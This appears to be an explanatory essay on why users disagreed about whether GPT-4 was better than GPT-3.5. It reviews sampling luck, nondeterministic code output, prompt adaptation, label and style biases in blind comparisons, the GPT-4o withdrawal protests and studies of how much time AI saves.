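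Task mix can't explain why two programmers with the same kind of work disagreed, but luck can. Take the success rates OpenAI reported on HumanEval, 0.67 for GPT-4 and 0.48 for GPT-3.5, and assume that one model's result on a request does not affect the other's chances. A programmer who sends one request to both models will see one of three outcomes:

- Only GPT-4 succeeds: 0.67 × 0.52, or about 35%.
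- Only GPT-3.5 succeeds: 0.33 × 0.48, or about 16%.
- Both succeed or both fail: (0.67 × 0.48) + (0.33 × 0.52), or about 49%.

About one programmer in six would get better results from GPT-3.5, and half would see no difference. Trying a few more requests would help them tell the models apart less than one might expect.

| Requests sent to both models | GPT-4 solves more | Equal | GPT-3.5 solves more |
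|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 49% | 16% |
| 5 | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| 20 | 86% | 6% | 8% |
| 50 | 97% | 1% | 2% |

After five requests, 38% of programmers would still not have seen GPT-4 come out ahead.

The assumption of independence is too strong, since a problem that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. At the opposite extreme, GPT-4 solves everything that GPT-3.5 solves and another 19% of requests. GPT-3.5 then never does better than GPT-4, but a programmer sees no difference on 81% of requests, and 35% of programmers see no difference in five requests (0.81⁵). Both extremes give almost the same share of programmers who have no reason to think GPT-4 is better after five requests.

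How many requests would show the gap reliably? A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If d is the difference in success rates and q is the share of requests on which exactly one model succeeds, the number needed is roughly:

n = ((1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²)) / d)²

Here d is 0.19. If the two models' results are independent, q is 0.51 and n is about 108. If GPT-4 solves everything GPT-3.5 does, q is 0.19 and n is about 39. A careful programmer would therefore have needed to send roughly 40 to 110 requests to both models. Under the spring 2023 cap, 110 messages to GPT-4 would have used up more than four allowances. Probably few people ran such a test before making up their minds.

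Luck also matters more for users whose tasks show less difference between the models. By the same standard, the user who prefers GPT-4 79% of the time needs only about 20 blind comparisons to establish that it is better, while the user who prefers it 56% of the time needs about 500. Many light users who said they could not tell the models apart were probably describing accurately what they had seen.

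#### Would the same request give the same code?

The calculation treats each answer as a random draw. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues tested how far that is true of code in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023). They sent GPT-3.5 each of 829 programming problems five times in exactly the same words, then ran all five programs on the problem's tests.

For 65 of the 164 HumanEval problems (40%), at least one of the five programs passed every test while another passed none. Two people who typed the same request could therefore have received a working program and a failing one.

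Ouyang and colleagues also report that for 48% of the HumanEval problems, there was no test on which all five programs gave the same output. This figure can overstate how much the programs differed, because one program that crashes every time is enough to produce this result. On average, any two of the five programs agreed on 67% of test outputs.

Testers usually try to remove this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature from its default of 1 to 0. Even at 0, however, the five programs had no test output in common for 18% of HumanEval problems. The cause is uncertain, though one theory is small rounding differences in the calculations. Benchmark scores from a single run therefore also depend partly on luck. Only 21% of the 76 code generation studies that the researchers checked took this variation into account.

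GPT-4 seems to have been more consistent than GPT-3.5. The comparison below uses CodeContests, a set of 165 competition problems much harder than HumanEval, at the default temperature.

| Five answers to each CodeContests problem | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tests passed | 16% | 14% |
| Average gap between the best and worst answer | 24 points | 9 points |
| Problems where answers ranged from all tests passed to none | 6 | 2 |
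| Agreement between two answers, on average | 27% | 58% |

GPT-4 passed no more tests than GPT-3.5 here, but its answers varied less. Someone who tried a hard problem once might have seen GPT-3.5 do better by luck, while someone who tried it several times would have found GPT-4 more consistent but no more useful.

The size of the difference in consistency is open to some doubt. GPT-4's results were almost identical at temperatures 1 and 0, while GPT-3.5's changed a lot. GPT-4 may really have been less sensitive to the setting, or the setting may not have taken effect when the researchers ran GPT-4. At temperature 0, the two models were equally consistent (59%).

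Code tended to vary more and contain more errors when the problem description was longer. This is only a correlation, and longer descriptions may belong to harder problems, but it suggests that programmers with complicated requests had the most to gain from asking twice.

### Did GPT-4 need different prompts?

A better model may be able to follow instructions that the old one would have ignored. Someone who keeps using short prompts written for the old model will then see only part of the improvement.

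Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured this with OpenAI's image models. In December 2023, they randomly gave people DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which. A third group had DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 secretly rewriting their prompts. Everyone saw a target image and had 25 minutes to recreate it with at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus that tripled their pay. Software scored how closely each result matched the target. The analysis covered 1,893 people.

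People with DALL-E 3 produced closer matches, by about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer and were more likely to refine a previous prompt than start again. To find out how much the prompts had contributed, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. This let them split the total gain into two parts:

total gain = [Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)]

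Q is the average match with the target. The first bracket is the gain from the model alone, which was 51% of the total. The second is the gain from better prompts, which made up nearly all the rest. This roughly even split is uncertain because the estimate for prompts was imprecise (p = 0.024), and their true share could be much smaller or larger.

The new prompts made no detectable difference when the researchers ran them on DALL-E 2, so a user could not have prepared for the better model by writing better prompts for the old one. Users improved their prompts by experimenting with DALL-E 3, which people of all skill levels seemed able to do. Having GPT-4 rewrite the prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, often because it added details that the user had not asked for.

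If the same were true of text, a subscriber who reused old GPT-3.5 prompts in GPT-4 would have seen about half the improvement available to someone who experimented with new ones. Jahani and colleagues expect the general mechanism to apply to text, but they studied only one upgrade of one image model and say the mechanism still needs testing elsewhere.

The effect may be smaller for many text requests, because the participants were trying to match a picture in detail and so always had more to describe. A person who wants the capital of Mongolia or a birthday poem has little to add. The result seems more likely to carry over to long, specific requests, such as a program that must meet ten conditions, because GPT-3.5 might have lost track of some of them.

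*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) offers a little evidence from text tasks. In its experiment, some management consultants got GPT-4 and others got GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to prompt it. On creative and analytical tasks, GPT-4 alone raised the average grade by 1.31 points on a ten-point scale, and GPT-4 with the training raised it by 1.48, so the training accounted for only about 12% of the larger gain. This doesn't support the idea that a short lesson in prompting would have doubled what people got from GPT-4. However, it isn't a direct test of prompt adaptation, because the consultants without training could also experiment, and none of the consultants used GPT-3.5.

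### How did people generalise from a few answers?

Nobody can try a model on everything, so users have to extrapolate from the tasks they try. This usually works with people. If a student can solve a calculus problem, we can safely assume the student can add. Language models have less predictable gaps, so similar assumptions about them can fail.

For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 examples of such extrapolation. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again about the first. The questions came from 79 sets of test questions on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

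For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Seeing a correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, gave them little reason to revise their estimate for an arithmetic question. Vafa and colleagues therefore focused on pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates, then trained a small language model to predict when they would change.

It predicts that a wrong answer changes people's expectations more often than a right one, 46% of the time compared with 32%. This is clearest when the first question is simple. A correct answer to a basic question about colour does little to convince people that the model can answer chemistry questions, but a wrong one makes them doubt it. A newcomer who got a silly mistake from GPT-4 on their first request could therefore have decided not to use it for much harder work that it would have done well.

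#### Can a better model give its users worse results?

People also use their impressions to decide what to ask next. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as:

Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x))

Here f is the model, x is a question, and t is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. The term h(x|f) is the share of the user's questions that are x, and it can depend on the model. An ordinary benchmark asks every model the same questions, so a model that answers more of them correctly always scores higher. When users choose the questions, a model that can answer more questions may not score higher, because users may ask it different ones.

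Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first model soon learn to ask it only for arithmetic, so every answer is right. Users of the second see it solve a multivariable problem, reasonably conclude that it is good at maths, and ask it all three kinds of question equally often. A third of the answers they get are wrong, even though their model can do more than the first.

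The researchers tested whether this happened with real models by combining the predicted expectations with the actual answers of eight models. The score below measures how well expectations matched performance (1 is best). The threshold is how confident a user must be before relying on an answer, and a higher threshold gives more weight to the model's mistakes.

| Confidence the user requires | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
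|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident where mistakes have serious consequences. This conclusion is weak for choosing between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because their scores at 99% differ by only 0.003 and each score is based on 500 pairs of questions. The scores also use predictions of people's expectations, and the people surveyed were judging an unnamed model.

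Both scores are poor, which may be the more important result. At the 99% threshold, the score is close to people's average doubt about questions the model gets wrong, so a score of 0.38 means they would give the model roughly a 62% chance of being right on those questions. GPT-4 got fewer questions wrong, but people were no better at telling which ones. Users could therefore have formed quite different impressions of GPT-4 depending on which answers they saw first.

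The survey also measured only what people infer from one answer, while most users saw many before they reached a verdict. It pooled everyone's judgments, so it can't show whether some people generalise more cautiously than others.

### Where GPT-4 helped and where it misled

The experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, whose results first circulated in 2023, shows how much people's experiences with a single model could differ. The researchers recruited 758 people at Boston Consulting Group, a large management consultancy, and randomly assigned them to use no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with prompting lessons. The experiment used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023.

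About half of the consultants were given 18 tasks in developing and launching an imaginary new shoe, from proposing ideas to writing a press release. Those who had GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster, and earned grades about 32% higher than those without it. The consultants who had done worse on an earlier task without AI gained the most, like the slower translators in Merali's experiment.

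The rest had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed how it should be read. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when given all of this material. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84% chose the right brand, compared with 71% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and also had the prompting lessons.

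The researchers call this uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do a "jagged technological frontier". A consultant who had worked on the shoe would have recommended GPT-4 to colleagues. One who had worked on the brands and later learned the answer would have warned them against it, and both would have been right about their own task.

The experiment does not show how common such traps were. The researchers tested and revised the brand problem in advance until they had one that GPT-4 would get wrong without close guidance, so the 71% and 60% figures don't measure its usual performance. Inventing a shoe and reading a spreadsheet are also different jobs, although the researchers designed the two sets of tasks to be similar in complexity. Some failures Vafa and colleagues found are closer to a true trap. Llama 2, for example, correctly tracked one footballer's changes of position but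 failed on an almost identical question about a teammate.

None of the consultants used GPT-3.5 either, so the experiment cannot show how much GPT-4's advantage over it varied between tasks. It does show that a person could use GPT-4 on a realistic problem, be misled, and have little chance of noticing. The consultants with GPT-4 finished the brand problem 18% to 30% faster than those without AI. Graders who did not know the right answer also found their recommendations clearer and more persuasive. Even their wrong recommendations scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher out of ten than wrong ones written without AI. Anyone judging only by the finished work would have had good reason to think that GPT-4 had helped.

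## How did expectations and style affect the verdict?

A subscriber who picked GPT-4 from ChatGPT's menu knew its name, its price and probably its reputation before reading its answers. In experiments, a flattering description raises people's opinion of a model but usually doesn't improve the work they do with it. Blind comparisons remove the influence of the name, but voters still tend to favour long, neatly formatted and cheerful answers. People can also be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them.

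### Could people see the difference without the label?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, once took part in a hackathon to find prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. He recalled that such prompts "definitely existed" but that "slam dunk" examples were hard to find, according to Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025).

In February 2025, GPT-4.5 reminded Karpathy of the hackathon. OpenAI had trained the new model with about ten times as much computing as GPT-4, and everything again seemed a little better in ways that were hard to point to. He then posted unlabelled answers from GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o to five prompts and asked readers to vote. GPT-4o won four of the five rounds.

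The poll is too small to show whether GPT-4.5 was hardly better or was better in ways the voters could not see. However many people voted, it covered only five prompts, and if each round were a coin toss, GPT-4o would win at least four of them about 19% of the time. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type. Even if voters would have favoured GPT-4.5 on 60% of all prompts, GPT-4o would still win at least four rounds in about 9% of five-prompt polls.

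Tests with right answers showed a much larger gain. GPT-4.5 hallucinated on 37.1% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o. On a programming benchmark that Willison also cites, GPT-4.5 scored 45% and GPT-4o 23.1%. So GPT-4.5 was clearly better at some things, but a vote on a few creative prompts was a poor way to find out. Some admirers of GPT-4.5 blamed the voters' taste, but that is hard to prove because there is no objective way to decide which poem or joke is better.

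### What happens when only the description changes?

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues gave each of 162 people one of six models: GPT-3.5, a version of GPT-4 Turbo presented as GPT-4, GPT-5, or one of three Claude models. Participants first read a web page introducing their model, but for two-thirds of them the page described a stronger or weaker model from the same company. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a sales job and invent funny phrases from sets of initials.

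Reading the page was enough to change their expectations:

| What the page described | Expected usefulness and ease (1–5) | Expected intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model than the real one | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The real model | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| A weaker model than the real one | 3.96 | 4.79 |

If the ratings follow a normal distribution, there is about a 68% chance that a random person from the top row rated the model's intelligence higher than a random person from the bottom row did.

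The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. The best model in a family can't be oversold and the worst can't be undersold, so the people with the inflated description had weaker models on average. That makes the remaining difference notable, although Morabito and colleagues did not test whether it could be due to chance.

The quality of the finished work depended on which model people used. The model's description had no detectable effect on quality, but it did change how people worked. On the task with the initials, people who expected a strong model sent more, shorter messages and stayed closer to the model's wording. Those who expected a weak one wrote longer messages and collaborated more.

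Participants' opinions of the model rose when it met their expectations and fell when it didn't, but had no clear relationship to the quality of their work. The second finding is weaker than the paper's title implies. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades for the OpenAI models barely agreed with those of human raters (a correlation of 0.18). Grades that noisy could hide a real link between quality and opinion. The tasks also took one short session and included no programming, where a failed answer is harder to overlook.

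The results suggest that GPT-4's reputation could have both raised and lowered users' opinions of it. Publicity about its bar exam result would have made a new subscriber's first impression more favourable, but it also set a standard that an ordinary email written by GPT-4 could hardly meet. Two subscribers could therefore have received equally good answers but judged GPT-4 differently because one had expected more.

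Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, found a similar effect with star ratings. They offered people a five-star model said to use a lot of energy and a three-star model said to use little. Both were GPT-4o mini. The 68 people who chose the three-star option reported lower satisfaction than the 105 who chose the five-star option (a median of 5.33 compared with 6.00) and lower quality (5.00 compared with 5.33). But participants chose for themselves, so the stars may not be the only cause. People who care about energy use may also be harder to please.

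Even an AI system that does nothing can seem to help. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles with a system that supposedly adapted to them. They expected to do better with it and largely still believed in it afterwards, although they made no fewer errors. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) found that people worked faster and better with a fake AI system even after the researchers told them to expect poor results. The two studies differ on whether belief improves performance, but in both, people's experience was a poor guide to what the system did.

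AI judges have the same weakness. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude score each other's writing under true and false names. Claude's score fell from 60% under its own name to about 18% when the researchers labelled its writing "Gemini".

### How do length and formatting win votes?

Reputation should matter little in Chatbot Arena's blind votes, unless voters recognise a model from its writing. But voters still see how long each answer is and how it looks. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated how much this matters by adding four features to the site's rating formula: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. With length alone, the formula is roughly:

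P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, and γ is how strongly voters favour longer answers. The relative difference in length is z = (L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B), where L_A and L_B are the answers' lengths in tokens. Dividing by the total means 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

A statistical fit to all the votes estimates the models' strengths and γ together. It can separate them because the same model's answers are sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter. If two models are equally strong, one writes 300 tokens and the other 200, and γ is 1, then z is 0.2 and the longer answer wins 55% of the votes. "Style control" ranks the models by a and b alone, as if every pair of answers had the same length and formatting, so these two models tie.

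Li and colleagues found that length mattered far more than formatting. With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

The researchers acknowledge that the correction can go too far. Some answers are longer because they work through the problem properly, and adjusting for length removes some of the credit they deserve. There is some evidence that the adjustment helps on balance, at least for AI judges. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied a similar adjustment to an automatic test in which a model picks the better answer, and the test's correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

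Arena, as the site is now called, also found in a later analysis that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Correcting for tone and emojis as well as formatting lowered Grok-3's rank and raised Claude 3.7's. Again, the positive answers may have been better in other ways.

Voters sometimes penalize poor presentation more heavily than mistakes. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. These preferences can also shape the models, because developers train them on human ratings. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that replacing less than 1% of the training data with biased examples created a strong preference for particular formats.

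We can't tell from this whether style widened or narrowed GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, since that depends on which model wrote the longer and more attractive answers. People also don't always prefer longer answers. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found that people tended to prefer GPT-3.5's conversational replies to those of GPT-4o, a much newer model. The researchers examined 60 replies on which the scores differed and found GPT-4o wordier and less engaging. The sample is small, but it suggests that someone who mainly wanted to chat could reasonably have preferred the weaker model.

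Speed may also affect votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting. GPT-4 took about three times as long as GPT-3.5 to answer, so a correction like this might have raised GPT-4's score among impatient users.

### Did frequent releases make progress feel smaller?

A new model seems like a smaller improvement when people compare it with its immediate predecessor. Karpathy's poll compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, which came out 14 months after the original GPT-4 and was already better.

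Epoch AI, a research institute, compared the step from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (August 2025). By METR's measure, the length of task a model could complete half the time grew 36-fold in the first step and 25-fold in the second. Both increases are consistent with the long-term trend, yet many people found GPT-5 disappointing.

The number of releases in between is a likely reason. Most people knew of only one model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which was GPT-3.5. If the 36-fold gain had come in two equal steps, each would have been sixfold. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, among others. With six equal steps, each step of the 25-fold gain would have been only about 1.7-fold. The real steps were uneven, but someone who tried every new model never saw the whole gain at once.

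Epoch AI also compared benchmark scores and found large gains in both periods. These gains are weaker evidence because Epoch AI deliberately chose well-known tests that the earlier model had struggled with, which left plenty of room to improve. On three tests, it had no results for the original GPT-4 and used a later version, so it may understate the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Timing may have had a similar effect on opinions of GPT-4. It came out less than four months after ChatGPT, when many people were still getting used to a computer that could write a passable essay at all, and somewhat better essays were a modest change by comparison. A free user who stayed with GPT-3.5 until GPT-4o arrived in May 2024 would have seen a larger jump. This is only a plausible explanation, because Epoch AI measured the models' abilities, not people's opinions of them.

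### Why did users want GPT-4o back?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from most ChatGPT accounts. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend or companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Some of those who relied on it for work had spent a long time learning its quirks and adjusting their prompts, so even a better model would have slowed them down at first. Others objected mainly to losing the choice.

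In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), very few protesters argued about performance. Of its 150 posts, 87 expressed emotional attachment or dependency and only 6 compared what the models could do. Attachment was much more common in Japanese posts (78%) than in English ones (38%). *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which covers roughly 57,000 posts, found less sentiment. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

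These studies describe the protesters and provide little evidence about ordinary users. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, all using a hashtag that called for keeping the model. OpenAI reported that by early 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. That figure understates the model's popularity among those who could use it, because free users no longer had the option. If about one user in twenty paid, the share among subscribers was closer to 2%.

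People can also be wrong about what they miss. Many protesters called GPT-4o's successors cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which tested that complaint, concluded that the difference was something other than empathy. The preference could still be real, whatever its cause. Someone who wants pleasant company has no reason to defer to a programming benchmark, and a subscriber who missed an older model's tone may have been right about its value to them.

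### Can people tell how much AI has helped them?

Unlike enjoyment of a conversation, time saved can be measured. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with experienced programmers in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

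Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The developers forecast how long each task would take fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Economists and machine-learning experts misjudged it even more, predicting that AI would save 39% and 38% of the time, respectively.

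Becker and colleagues suggest several causes of the slowdown. The projects were large, and the developers knew them very well and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. It is less clear why the developers didn't notice they were slower. Some said working with AI took less effort, and people may mistake easier work for faster work. Screen recordings also showed them spending less time writing code and more time prompting, waiting and reviewing, which may have felt less like work.

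The trial covered only 16 people, all experts in their own code, so it does not show that AI slowed programmers down in general. Its participants also did not compare two models. But the trial is a good reason to be careful with claims like one consultant's report of saving more than $200 in a few minutes with GPT-4, since the consultant had not measured how long the same work took without it.

A follow-up found signs of a speedup with newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten of the original developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for 47 new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason.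 METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred others.

The developers' predictions in the follow-up were somewhat informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on the tasks where developers had expected AI to save a substantial amount of time. People may therefore have some sense of which jobs AI will help with, even when they misjudge how much time it saves.
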